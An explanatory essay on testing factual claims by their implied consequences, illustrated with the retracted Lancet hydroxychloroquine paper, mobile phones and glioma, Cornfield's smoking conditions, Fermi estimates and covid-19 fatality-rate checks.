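# Checking a factual claim against the consequences it would imply

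## What the method is and why it can refute a claim

One way to check a factual claim is to work out what else would have to be true if the claim were true, and to look for that instead. In May 2020 the *Lancet* published a paper on chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, malaria drugs that doctors were then trying against covid-19. It drew on the records of some 96,000 hospital patients across six continents. The paper listed 609 of those patients in five Australian hospitals by 14 April, so Australia as a whole must have had at least 609 people hospitalised with the disease by then. In StatsChat's *Austral….asia?* (2020), a blog post, the biostatistician Thomas Lumley compared this with a newspaper interview of 10 April, which gave a count of 263 hospitalised cases in the entire country. The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020) reported on an open letter from 146 researchers, according to which the paper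 also showed more hospital deaths in Australia than the country had recorded. On 5 June some of its authors retracted the paper because they could not complete an independent audit of its data, as *COVID-19 therapeutics* recounts.

Lumley tested the claim without access to the patient records. He checked an implied consequence, which is something else that would have to be true, or very probably would be, if the claim were true. The method consists of deriving such a consequence, estimating how large it should be, and checking whether it occurred. It is most useful when the claim can't be checked directly but a consequence can. A missing consequence is stronger evidence against the claim when the claim makes that consequence more likely.

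### The strict form

In its strict form the argument has three lines:

1. If the claim is true, the consequence is true.
2. The consequence is not true.
3. So the claim is not true.

Logicians call this pattern *modus tollens*. Anyone who accepts the two premises has to accept the conclusion, although, as the essay *One Man’s Modus Ponens* points out, a valid argument cannot make its conclusion more certain than its premises. The pattern does not work in reverse, so finding that a consequence is true does not prove the claim. If Australia had counted 5,000 hospitalised patients by mid-April, the figure would have fitted a genuine study and an invented one equally well.

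Premise 1 must hold without exception, and it does so only for a logical consequence, one that cannot be false if the claim is true. The Australian comparison uses such a consequence, because five hospitals in a country cannot have admitted more patients than all the country's hospitals combined. Mathematicians use the same method in proofs. *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes Timothy Gowers's version of a very old example, the claim that some fraction p/q, with p and q whole numbers, equals 2 when squared. If so, p² = 2q². The number of factors of 2 in p² must be even, because it is double the number in p. The number in q² is even for the same reason, so 2q², which has one more, has an odd number. No whole number can have both an even and an odd number of factors of 2, so no such fraction exists.

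### The probabilistic form

Most claims about the world have few logical consequences that anyone can check, but many causal ones. These are effects that would follow through some mechanism if the claim were true, and so only with some probability. *Large Effects Can’t Prove Small Causes*, an online essay, discusses a rumour from early 2020. Chinese phone companies had lost 21 million subscriptions within a few months, and some people took this as a sign that the government was hiding covid-19 deaths. The essay argues that 21 million deaths would be 1.5% of the population, and that other evidence of a cover-up on that scale would surely have come out. This argument is good but not strict, because for evidence to come out, people have to notice, talk and get past the censors, and any of these steps can fail.

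Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, objected more directly that the three Chinese operators had 1.58 billion subscriptions in a country of 1.4 billion people, so a drop in subscriptions need not mean that people had died. It also warned that China's official death count was unreliable, so refuting the 21 million figure did not show that the government's figure of 4,600 was correct.

Once the link is only probable, the three-line argument stops being valid. If a lottery is fair, a given ticket will almost certainly lose; yet when that ticket wins, nobody should conclude that the lottery was rigged. What matters is how probable the observation would be if the claim were false, compared with how probable it would be if the claim were true. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, puts this in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the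 probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of not finding the consequence if the claim is true ÷ probability of not finding it if the claim is false)

The prior odds are those before looking and the posterior odds those after. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio.

In an invented case, someone says that the largest factory in a small town shut for good at the start of last month, and a listener gives this a probability of 50%, or odds of 1. If the factory did shut, the town's unemployment claims would rise 90% of the time. If it did not, they would still rise 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons. The listener checks and finds no rise. That outcome had a probability of 10% if the story is true and 80% if it is false, so the likelihood ratio and the posterior odds are both 0.125, which is a probability of about 11%. A rise would have given a ratio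 of 90 to 20, or 4.5, and a probability of about 82%.

The listener could also have checked, for example, whether a restaurant near the factory gate had closed or whether a production line was idle in the last week of the month.

| Consequence | Seen if the claim is true | Seen if it is false | Claim after not finding it | Claim after finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment claims rose | 90% | 20% | 11% | 82% |
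| A nearby restaurant closed | 30% | 20% | 47% | 60% |
| The factory made nothing in the last week | 100% | 20% | 0% | 83% |

The restaurant is nearly useless as a test. Restaurants often survive a factory closure, so finding it open lowers the claim's probability only to about 47%. The idle production line is a logical consequence of the claim, so if the line is running, the formula gives the same result as the strict form, with a likelihood ratio of zero and a probability of zero for the claim. Raising a consequence's probability under the claim from 90% to 100% adds little support when the listener finds the consequence, and almost all of the gain comes when the consequence is absent and counts against the claim.

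The result also depends on how confident the listener was beforehand. A listener who was already 95% sure of the closure, perhaps after hearing about it from a friend who worked there, has prior odds of 19 to 1. If unemployment claims don't rise, the odds fall to about 2.4 to 1, which is still a 70% probability of closure.

### Auxiliary assumptions

The 90% in this example depends on an unstated assumption that the factory's workers live in the town and claim their benefits there. An assumption like this, needed to get from the claim to the consequence, is called an auxiliary assumption. Suppose the listener is only 60% sure of it, and that if the workers live elsewhere, a rise is as likely as in any other month. The chance of a rise, given a closure, is then 0.6 × 90% plus 0.4 × 20%, or 62%. This doubt weakens the test even if the listener has done everything else correctly, because finding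 no rise now lowers the probability of the claim to about 32% instead of 11%.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, saw that the strict form has the same weakness. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the two speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water, and the physicist François Arago took this result to have conclusively refuted the theory. Duhem disagreed, because deriving the speed in water also requires other assumptions, including some about the forces that water exerts on the projectiles. Premise 1 should therefore read "if the claim *and all the assumptions* are true, the consequence is true", and a failed prediction shows only that the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false. For this reason, Duhem denied that experimental refutation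 is equivalent to a mathematician's proof by contradiction, though the two are similar.

Duhem meant his point only for physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that later philosophers have tended to extend it to every field of inquiry, and something similar happens even in mathematics. Alongside his fraction, Gowers gives the equation x² + 1 = 0, whose solution cannot be positive, negative or zero. This seems to refute the idea that the equation has a solution, but mathematicians kept the solution, the imaginary number *i*, and gave up the assumption that every number must be positive, negative or zero.

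The *Lancet* case also relied on assumptions. One was that the figure of 263 covered everyone admitted up to that date, not just the patients in hospital that day, though the comparison of deaths does not depend on this. Another was that the five hospitals were in Australia. Surgisphere, the company that supplied the data, rejected this second assumption, saying that one hospital in Asia had listed itself under "Australasia". The published correction cut the Australian total to 63.

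An assumption brought in to rescue a claim can be checked in the same way as the claim, and Lumley then worked out what the explanation implied. If it was right, a single Asian hospital that classed itself as Australasian must have admitted 546 confirmed covid-19 patients by 14 April. Papua New Guinea had recorded eight cases by the end of May, and Timor-Leste 24. Indonesia might have had a hospital with that many patients, but such a hospital was unlikely to call itself Australasian, or to have signed up to a new database in the middle of a pandemic.

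### Silence as evidence

Perhaps people use the method most often when they say "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now." The implied consequence is that a report would have reached the speaker, and the absence of one is the evidence against the claim. Logic textbooks have long listed such reasoning as a fallacy called the argument from ignorance. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) defend some versions of it as legitimate when read as arguments about probability, and consider the textbook examples weak rather than unsound.

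The philosopher Sanford Goldberg worked out in 2010 when the inference is a good one. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, a paper in the journal *Episteme*, sets out Goldberg's conditions with the example of Victoria, an office worker in Manhattan who overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States and dismisses it because she has seen nothing in the news. Five things have to hold for her belief to be reliable enough to count as knowledge:

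- Some source exists that is disposed to report on such matters.
- That source reliably uncovers and publicises them.
- Enough time has passed for it to have done so.
- Victoria has come across no such report.
- She would have come across one if the source had published it.

For Goldberg, whether she is *justified* is a slightly different question. It depends on how well she senses the way news travels in her community, and she can be justified even on a day when, unknown to her, the newspapers can't report.

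War with Canada easily meets these conditions. Much else does not, and the person drawing the inference may not notice the difference. Goldberg, writing in the Illinois Times, describes a friend who flatly denied that extreme world poverty had fallen over two decades, because he would have heard about it. It had fallen a great deal, with little news coverage. The *Episteme* paper imagines a white industrial worker in 1980s Detroit who hears that the police keep stopping black drivers without cause, and who disbelieves it because his newspaper has never mentioned it. It argues that racial prejudice makes newspapers less likely to report such stops, so the lack of coverage is no evidence that they are not happening. By contrast, one of Lumley's objections to the *Lancet* study looks strong by Goldberg's standard. A software system released only the year before was supposedly collecting live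 clinical data from 671 hospitals, and nobody else in the health-data industry seemed to have noticed, though they had every professional reason to.

Historians argue from silence when they infer that an event did not happen because no surviving author mentions it. The philosopher Timothy McGrew expressed this argument in probabilities in 2014, and Zachary Milstead explains his scheme in *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018). It multiplies three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event if it happened, that the author would have recorded it after noticing it, and that the record would have survived and become known to historians today. The product approximates the chance of having the evidence if the event occurred, though strictly it is a minimum.

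Suppose the event has a 50% prior probability, and an author would almost never record an event that did not happen. If each of the three steps has a probability of 0.9, their product is about 0.73, and the author's silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each step has a probability of 0.67, the product is about 0.3, and silence raises that probability only to about 59%. Such arguments seem stronger than they are because 0.67 sounds reasonably high for any single step.

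An argument from silence is weaker when it depends on more steps. Milstead applies the scheme to Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity, who held that the second-century bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John because the later historian Eusebius never reports Papias mentioning them. For a mention to reach us, Papias had to notice the Gospels, record them and have his record survive, and Eusebius then had to do the same with Papias's mention. If each of these six steps has a probability of 0.6, Eusebius's silence raises the probability that Papias did not know the Gospels only from 50% to about 51%.

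Goldberg's all-or-nothing conditions concern much the same things as McGrew's steps, which come in degrees. The main exception is the waiting time, which matters a good deal for this morning's news but hardly at all for Papias.

### Outside facts and the source's other answers

In nearly all these cases, somebody compared a consequence with outside facts, such as a national case count or a newspaper's coverage. Consistency checks instead rely on comparing a consequence with other answers from the same source. If a witness gives two answers that cannot both be true, a listener who knows nothing else about the matter can still tell that at least one is false.

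The *Lancet* correction shows the limits of checking a paper's figures only against each other. According to the BMJ, it lowered the Australian total from 609 to 63 and raised the Asian total from 7,555 to 8,101. Both changes are exactly 546, so the new figures are consistent with each other. But Lumley could not think of a hospital to which the 546 patients might have gone, and consistency within the paper could not resolve that problem.

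The internal comparison matters more when outside facts are hard to get, as they often are for people who supervise language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns to predict what comes next in text by training on enormous amounts of it. Its developers then train it further, rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Both stages favour text that reads like a good answer, and a false sentence can read as well as a true one. A model that has learned little about a subject may still give a fluent, confident reply. Many models now search the web or run calculations before they answer, which prevents some of these errors but not all.

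The overseer is the person or system that must decide whether to trust a model's output. Sometimes the overseer can look the answer up. But a forecast for 2035 has no ground truth yet (no known correct answer to grade it against), and a long technical argument may take weeks to read or be beyond the overseer's expertise. In such cases, the overseer can still derive a smaller, easily checked claim from the answer, or ask the model further questions and see whether its replies can all be true together.

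## Deriving consequences and choosing which to test

Epidemiologists often have to test a claim about what causes a disease by its consequences, because they cannot run the decisive experiment. They cannot make thousands of people use a mobile phone for twenty years and keep phones away from thousands of others. In 2011 the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO) rated mobile phone radiation as a possible cause of cancer in humans. It relied mainly on two sets of results about glioma, a brain tumour that kills most adult patients within five years. One came from Interphone, a large international study, and the other from a Swedish group led by Lennart Hardell. Both used case-control studies, which compare patients' past phone use with that of similar people without the disease.

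If phones cause glioma, much else should be true, and six questions bring out most of it:

- **What must have happened earlier?** The patients must have used phones before their tumours appeared, and the radiation must have reached the part of the brain where the tumours grew.
- **What else would the same cause produce?** The radiation also reaches other tissue near the handset, so tumours of the hearing nerve might increase too.
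- **Who else would it affect?** Phone users everywhere, including those in countries that took no part in the studies.
- **When?** Cases would rise some years after phones became common, and not before.
- **In what proportion to exposure?** People who spend more hours on the phone would have more tumours.
- **Who would have recorded it?** Cancer registries, which log the diagnoses in a region.

It is easy to list more consequences of a claim, and language models can now do this automatically, but many consequences make poor tests. A good one is probable if the claim is true and improbable if it is false. If the claim is that mobile phones cause brain tumours, a rise in tumours of the temporal lobe is a poor test. Phones could cause such a rise because the temporal lobe lies close to the ear, but better scanners would also increase the number of tumours that doctors locate there. A rise in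 all gliomas that begins after phones spread is a better test because it has fewer other explanations.

It also matters who made the record. Case-control studies of phone use depend on memory, and someone with a brain tumour may recall past phone use differently from a healthy person. Registries avoid this problem because they count diagnoses without relying on anyone's memory of phone use. Similarly, the Australian case count that Lumley set against the *Lancet* paper did not come from the company that supplied the paper's data, so errors in that company's data would not affect it.

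Finally, analysts should fix the prediction before looking at the data. They can divide the gliomas in a registry by age, sex, location and grade. If they examine twenty independent subgroups, each with a 5% chance of showing a rise by luck, the chance that at least one will show a rise is 64%.

### Mobile phones and glioma

The published studies had already fixed the prediction in this case, because each gave a relative risk: the rate of glioma among phone users divided by the rate among non-users. Little, Rajaraman and colleagues (2012), in *Mobile phone use and glioma risk*, worked out what those figures implied for the United States. They used 12 registries' records of 24,813 non-Hispanic white adults who were diagnosed between 1992 and 2008, a period in which phone use rose from almost nobody to almost everybody. Their baseline was the average rate for 1992–96, when there were fewer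 than 15 subscriptions per 100 people. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

projected rate = baseline rate × (1 + share of people exposed × (relative risk − 1))

The exposed share includes only people who got a phone long enough ago for a tumour to have appeared, so it shrinks as the assumed delay grows. With a relative risk of 1.5 and a ten-year delay, the projection for 2008 was 10.7% above the baseline. By this formula, that implies about 21% of people had a phone by 1998. Little and colleagues also ran a more detailed version, which used each study's own risks for different delays and hours of use.

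| Assumption | Glioma rate in 2008 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk of 1.5 for all users, ten-year delay | 19.5 | 18.5–20.7 |
| Risks from the Swedish study | 25.5 | 24.2–27.0 |
| Risks from Interphone | 16.5 | 15.6–17.5 |
| Risks from Interphone, with any below 1 raised to 1 | 18.2 | 17.3–19.3 |
| **Observed** | **17.7** | **16.5–19.0** |

The rates are cases per 100,000 people a year for men aged 60–64 in Los Angeles, the model's reference group. The observed rate was the same in 2008 as in the baseline years.

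The Swedish estimates clearly failed, with a projected rate about 44% above the observed rate. Registries record some cases late, which might have lowered the 2008 figure by about 4%, far too little to explain the gap. The result for a relative risk of 1.5 with a ten-year delay is less clear, because the two intervals overlap. Little and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a modest increase, but they do rule out a rise of 20% or more, which would generally follow from a relative risk of at least 2 or a delay of five years or less.

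Interphone's estimates were consistent with the registry data, mainly because they implied so little change in the national glioma rate. *Bioelectromagnetics Research within an Australian Context* reports that the study found no overall increase in risk, only a 40% increase among the people with the most hours of calls, which the investigators thought was probably due to bias. This group was so small that the increase would barely change the national rate, so the registry data cannot distinguish Interphone's figures from no effect at all. The data are evidence against another Interphone result, that regular users had about 19% fewer gliomas than other people. The national rate did not fall noticeably, as it should have if phones protected their users.

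The most important auxiliary assumption is how long phones would take to cause a tumour. If they took thirty years, a flat rate up to 2008 would be weak evidence against the claim. Little and colleagues answer that the Swedish study itself reported an appreciable risk within ten years, so assuming a longer delay cannot reconcile its figures with the flat rate. They also argue that phone radiation is too weak to break DNA directly and so would probably act late in a tumour's development, which implies a short delay. This second argument is weaker because it concerns the timing of a mechanism that nobody has shown to exist.

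Their data also showed gliomas of the temporal lobe rising by 0.73% a year, which appeared to support the claim. But these tumours rose no faster after 1996 than before, and tumours with a poorly specified location fell by 2.35% a year, as one would expect if doctors were getting better at locating them. A similar rise had begun in Britain in the late 1970s, before mobile phones were in use.

Deltour, Auvinen and colleagues (2012), in *Mobile phone use and incidence of glioma in the Nordic countries 1979-2008*, ran the same kind of check on Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. EMF-Portal, a database of research on electromagnetic fields, summarises their method and results. They had 35,250 cases from a population of 16 million adults, and glioma rates had risen by only 0.4% a year among men and 0.3% among women. They then simulated men aged 40–59, the heaviest phone users, under 40 scenarios.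 These combined five relative risks from 0.8 to 2.0 with four delays from 1 to 15 years, and applied the risk either to all users or only to people with at least 1,640 hours of calls. The observed trend ruled out the following:

| Who is at risk | Relative risk | Ruled out for delays of up to |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 2.0 | 15 years |
| All users | 1.5 | 10 years |
| All users | 1.2 | 5 years |
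| Heavy users only | 2.0 | 5 years |

The analysis could not rule out a relative risk of 1.1 at any delay, or a relative risk of 1.5 confined to heavy users at any delay. Co-author Maria Feychting told Karolinska Institutet (2012) that the analysis gave no information about risks that appear only after 20 or 30 years.

Researchers who believe that phones are harmful have objected to the whole approach. *Increasing Rates of Brain Tumours in the Swedish National Inpatient Register* argues that national trends are weaker evidence than case-control studies because nobody knows which patients used phones. In a dispute over children's brain tumours, researchers calculated that a relative risk of 2.15 after three years of regular use would have raised the Swedish rate among 5- to 19-year-olds by about 50% in a decade, but the rate did not rise. Söderqvist and colleagues replied in *Childhood brain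 tumour risk and its association with wireless phones* that "regular use" meant as little as one call a week for six months, which may be too loose a measure to matter. However, the relative risk being tested relied on the same measure, so the objection undermines the original finding as much as the check.

The WHO-commissioned review partly addresses the complaint about missing individual data, because it assembled studies that compare individual people. Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, selected 63 papers published between 1994 and 2022. According to *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation*, they found no association between mobile phones and glioma, and no increase in risk with years since first use or total hours of calls. *Trends in the incidence of brain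 cancer*, a study of Spanish registries, reports that the review found moderate-certainty evidence that phones probably do not increase the risk.

More recent registry data also give the claim little support. Zhang and Muscat (2025), in *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use*, found that malignant brain tumours among American adolescents and adults fell by 0.6% a year between 2000 and 2021. However, one type of tumour can become more frequent even as the total falls. *Trends in Intracranial Glioma Incidence and Mortality in the United States, 1975-2018* reports that gliomas as a whole became rarer from 1987 while glioblastoma, the most common kind, became more frequent.

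Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use*, accept that brain tumours take around 30 years to develop, and propose that phones make existing tumours grow faster. This claim has a different consequence, that patients should be getting younger. The Nordic figures up to 2008 don't show that, though a small shift could be hard to see. Rates fell among men under 40, held steady in middle age and rose slightly among men over 60.

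### Cornfield's condition

The same method can test a rival explanation. By the late 1950s, several studies had found that smokers developed lung cancer at about nine times the rate of non-smokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking was not the cause, and that some people had genes that made them more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues worked out what any such hidden factor would have to be like. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) reprints their proof, and the version here is slightly shorter.

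Suppose smoking has no effect on lung cancer and a hidden factor X is responsible. People with X get lung cancer at the rate r₁, and people without it at the lower rate r₂, whether or not they smoke. A share p₁ of smokers and a share p₂ of non-smokers have X.

1. The rate among smokers is R₁ = p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₂, and the rate among non-smokers is R₂ = p₂r₁ + (1 − p₂)r₂.
2. Multiply R₂ by p₁ and R₁ by p₂, then subtract. Most of the terms cancel, leaving p₁R₂ − p₂R₁ = r₂(p₁ − p₂).
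3. The right-hand side cannot be negative, because X must be more common among smokers if it is to explain their higher rate. So p₁R₂ is at least as large as p₂R₁.
4. Dividing both by p₂R₂ gives p₁/p₂ ≥ R₁/R₂.

Since R₁/R₂ is nine, X must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers have it, at least 90% of smokers must. If 20% do, X cannot be the explanation, because 180% of smokers would need to have it. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, gives a relative risk of about 60 for heavy smokers, so at most one non-smoker in 60 could have X.

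This follows logically from the rival explanation, so anyone who proposes a hidden factor has to accept it or add further assumptions. From 1959 on, a sceptic needed a factor of a definite strength, whereas before it had been enough to say that some unknown factor might be at work.

X must also raise the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold, because the smokers' rate cannot exceed r₁ and the non-smokers' rate cannot fall below r₂. A factor that meets both conditions may still be too weak. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) shows that the largest relative risk a hidden factor can produce is the product of the two ratios divided by one less than their sum. A factor that is nine times as common among smokers and raises the risk ninefold can therefore produce a relative risk of at most 81/17, or about 4.8. A relative risk of nine would require at least one of the two ratios to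 be about 17.5 or more.

Cornfield's proof assumes that people either have X or do not, whereas a gene can come in three combinations. Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, apply a more general version to Fisher's theory, using a study in which the relative risk was 10.7. For the theory to explain this relative risk, the ratio of the highest to the lowest odds of smoking among the genotypes must be at least 10.7, and so must the ratio of the highest to the lowest risk of lung cancer. The larger of the two ratios must be at least 40.8.

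Fisher's evidence for a genetic influence was that 51% of fraternal twin pairs differed in their smoking habits, compared with 24% of identical pairs. Schield contrasts this twofold difference with the required ninefold one, but concedes that the two ratios do not measure the same thing. The twin data suggest that genes affect smoking, but do not show how common any cancer-causing gene is among smokers.

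The algebra alone does not rule out such a factor, so Cornfield and colleagues also relied on the fact that nobody had found or suggested one. This is an argument from silence, and its strength depends on the kind of factor. Doctors would probably have noticed a habit or an illness that was nine times as common among smokers, but in 1959 they could not read people's genes.

The condition is also much less useful when the relative risk is small. Ding and VanderWeele discuss a study in which smokers died of coronary artery disease at 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers. Another study had found bad temper to be 2.6 times as common among smokers, so Cornfield's condition cannot exclude bad temper as the explanation. This does not show that bad temper is the cause. Schield's page on Cornfield quotes the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, who warns against dismissing small relative risks for this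 reason.

Cornfield and colleagues treated another objection in the same way. The statistician Joseph Berkson had argued that the studies following smokers and non-smokers over time might have started with unusually healthy non-smokers. Cornfield's group replied that, if so, the gap in death rates should narrow as the study went on and the initial selection wore off. Zwahlen recounts that the association between smoking and lung cancer was instead stronger in the later part of the study. This was a particularly good test because a narrowing gap was likely under Berkson's explanation, but there was no reason to expect one if smoking was harmful.

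### Negative controls and elaborate theories

Some consequences are things that should *not* happen. A negative control is an outcome that the supposed cause could not affect, so if the two are associated, something else must be responsible. In an invented example, elderly people who had a flu vaccine die 40% less often during the flu season than those who did not. The vaccine may have protected them, or frail people may have been less likely to get it. Deaths in the weeks before flu circulates can serve as a negative control, since a flu vaccine cannot prevent them. If vaccinated people die 30% less often in those weeks too, they were healthier to begin with.

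The control can also help correct the estimate. If the difference in health has the same effect in both periods, the vaccine's own effect is a relative risk of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86, which is a 14% reduction in deaths instead of 40%.

This correction relies on the auxiliary assumption that frailty matters no more in winter than in other seasons, which may be false. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to choose a control that the same hidden factors affect, and to state in advance the direction of bias they expect. However, *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* points out that an association with the control may still come from measurement error or another unrelated bias, and that two opposite biases may cancel out and make a flawed study look sound.

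Fisher's advice on how to get from an association to a cause was "Make your theories elaborate." He meant that a theory should make many separate predictions, so that researchers can check each one. Suppose a claim has three consequences, each with a probability of 80% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. If the claim's probability starts at 50%, it rises to about 95% if all three consequences occur and falls to about 2% if none does. If only two occur, it rises to about 67%.

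These figures assume that the three checks are independent. Three newspapers that copied the same press release would count as one check. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was more independent, since it came from registry trends, case-control studies, studies that followed people over time, and animal experiments, and no single mistake was likely to affect them all.

Fisher's genetic theory does poorly by his own standard. Lung cancer became far more common during the first half of the twentieth century, but a population's genes hardly change in fifty years. If the genes caused cancer whether or not their carriers smoked, the disease should have stayed about as common. People who doubted that smoking caused lung cancer therefore had to explain the increase separately, and they attributed it to better diagnosis, better records and an ageing population.

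## Estimating how large the consequence should be

In December 2016 Fox News reported that the US food stamp programme, which helps people on low incomes buy food, had lost $70 million to fraud, and presented this as a possible reason to abolish it. If fraud is bad enough to justify that, it should take up a noticeable share of the programme's budget. Calling Bullshit's *Foodstamp Fraud*, a case study from a university course, estimates the budget from guesses that most Americans could make. The country has about 300 million people, perhaps 10% of them get food stamps, and each might receive $1,000 a year:

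300 million × 10% × $1,000 = $30 billion

Fraud of $70 million is about 0.2% of the estimated budget. The guesses behind that estimate were not very accurate. About 45 million people actually received about $1,500 each, a total of $67.5 billion, which lowers the share to 0.1%. But the guesses were good enough, because the budget would have to be 1/43 of the estimate for the fraud to reach even 10% of it.

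This calculation is a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several factors that are easier to guess than the quantity itself. It tested only Fox's argument, and showed that $70 million was too little to justify abolishing the programme, but not that fraud was rare. Calling Bullshit had taken the $70 million figure on trust, and it turned out to be wrong. The Department of Agriculture demanded a correction, and the true loss to fraud was far higher.

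### Making the estimate

Fermi estimates are named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave from the first atomic bomb test passed him. He estimated from their movement that the explosion was 10 kilotons, when the true figure was 20. Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in *Fermi Estimates*, recommends putting a lower and an upper bound on any factor that is hard to guess and taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Someone with no idea how much television a 15-year-old watches may still be confident that it is between 2 and 400 minutes a day. The ordinary average is 201 minutes, which is about half the upper bound but about 100 times the lower one. The geometric mean is 28 minutes, about 14 times the lower bound and a fourteenth of the upper one.

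The next steps are to multiply the factors and compare the result with something already known. Muehlhauser tried to estimate how many new cars Americans buy in a year by multiplying 15 cars a month per dealer, 12 months, 7.5 dealers per town of at least 10,000 people, 300 such towns per county and 2,500 counties. He got about a billion cars and rejected the answer at once because the country has only about 300 million people. The town count is wrong, since 300 towns in each of 2,500 counties would give the United States 750,000 towns and at least 7.5 billion inhabitants. His second attempt started from the population and assumed that a third of Americans own a car and that one owner in 20 buys a new one each year, which gives sales of 5 million. The recorded figure for 2009 was about 5.5 million.

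Someone testing a claim should estimate the consequence before looking up the recorded figure, because anyone who already knows the figure can adjust a few guesses until the estimate matches it.

### How errors combine

Errors in the factors multiply, so it is easiest to follow them on a log scale, where a guess of twice the true value and a guess of half the true value are equally wrong. Suppose each factor has a twofold uncertainty, meaning that one standard deviation on this scale is a doubling or a halving. The true value then has about a 68% chance of lying between half the guess and twice the guess. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. Their variances add, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of factors, n:

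uncertainty of the product = 2^√n

If an estimate multiplies four independent factors, each uncertain by a factor of two, the product is uncertain by a factor of 2^√4, or four. Even if the claim is true and the recorded figure is accurate, the estimate will miss by a factor of four or more about 32% of the time, so a fourfold mismatch is weak evidence against the claim. A sixteenfold mismatch is two standard deviations. One at least that large happens by chance about 5% of the time, so it is strong evidence against the claim.

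One poorly known factor can account for nearly all the uncertainty in an estimate. If three of four factors are each uncertain by 10% and the last is uncertain fourfold, their product is uncertain by a factor of 4.04. Looking up a better value for the last factor helps far more than refining the other three.

The square-root rule fails when the errors share a cause. In the food stamp example, the estimates of the number of recipients and the benefit per person were both too low by a factor of 1.5, so the errors compounded and the budget estimate was too low by a factor of 2.25. This may have been chance, but a person who thinks of food stamps as a small programme would tend to underestimate both. The table shows how much a shared cause matters for four factors, each uncertain by a factor of two.

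| Errors in the four factors | One standard deviation | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| Partly shared (correlation of 0.5) | 9-fold | 80-fold |
| Entirely shared | 16-fold | 256-fold |

If the errors are entirely shared, a sixteenfold mismatch is no more surprising than a fourfold one is when they are independent.

### Santa Clara and New York

In April 2020 nobody knew what share of people infected with the covid-19 virus died, because most infections went unrecorded. Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, tested 3,330 residents for antibodies, which remain in the blood after an infection, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample and the accuracy of the test, they estimated that 48,000 to 81,000 people in the county had caught the virus, at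 least 50 times the number of confirmed cases. Fifty people in the county had died of covid-19 by 10 April, and they projected about 100 deaths by 22 April, three weeks after the infections. A hundred deaths among 48,000 to 81,000 infections gives a fatality rate of 0.12 to 0.2%.

Bailey (2020), in *COVID-19 Lethality Not Much Different Than Flu, Says New Study*, reported the result on the day it appeared, and added an update that applied the rate to New York City. The city had about 8.4 million residents. Its death toll had just passed 11,000, according to WABC's *Coronavirus News* (2020), after officials added 3,700 people who had probably died of covid-19 without ever taking a test. Dividing deaths by the fatality rate gives the number of infections:

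- At 0.12%, 11,000 ÷ 0.0012 = 9.2 million infections, which is more than the population.
- At 0.2%, 11,000 ÷ 0.002 = 5.5 million infections, or 65% of the population.

Bailey found it implausible that practically everyone in the city had already caught the virus. Within weeks, a survey estimated how many people had. Rosenberg, Tesoriero and colleagues (2020), in *Cumulative incidence and diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 infection in New York*, tested 15,101 shoppers at 99 grocery stores across New York State between 19 and 28 April. In the city, 20.2% had antibodies, or 22.7% after adjustment for test accuracy. The Santa Clara rates therefore required three to five times as many infections as the survey found.

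The numbers in this calculation are known well enough for a mismatch of that size to matter. It would mean little if the calculation rested on four guesses that could each be off by a factor of two. But the city's population was not in doubt, and neither the death count nor the infected share was likely to be wrong by that much. False positives inflate estimates of rare events, but they matter much less when a fifth of the people tested have antibodies. The weakest part of the comparison is the auxiliary assumption that the virus was about as deadly in New York as in Santa Clara.

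### What could rescue the low rate

Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income*, put the average time from infection to death at 20.2 days. Deaths up to 17 April therefore came mostly from infections up to about 28 March. Antibodies also take weeks to appear, so the survey covers nearly the same period, describing infections up to about 29 March. But the delay before death ranges from about 8 to 50 days, so many people infected in March died after 17 April. By mid-May the city had nearly 16,000 confirmed deaths and nearly 4,500 probable ones, about 20,400 in all. At a fatality rate of 0.2%, that many deaths would require 10.2 million infections. Some of those who died caught the virus in April, so the number of deaths to compare with the survey lies between 11,000 and 20,400. Allowing for the delay makes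 the 0.2% rate harder to defend.

Bendavid and colleagues acknowledged that their calculation ignored age. Levin, Hanage and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Age Specificity of Infection Fatality Rates for COVID-19*, found that the fatality rate roughly triples with every ten years of age, from 0.4% at 55 to 14% at 85. But New York's population was only slightly older than Santa Clara's, with 14.4% of residents aged 65 or over compared with 12.9%. Even if only people 65 or over died, this difference would raise the expected rate by just 12%.

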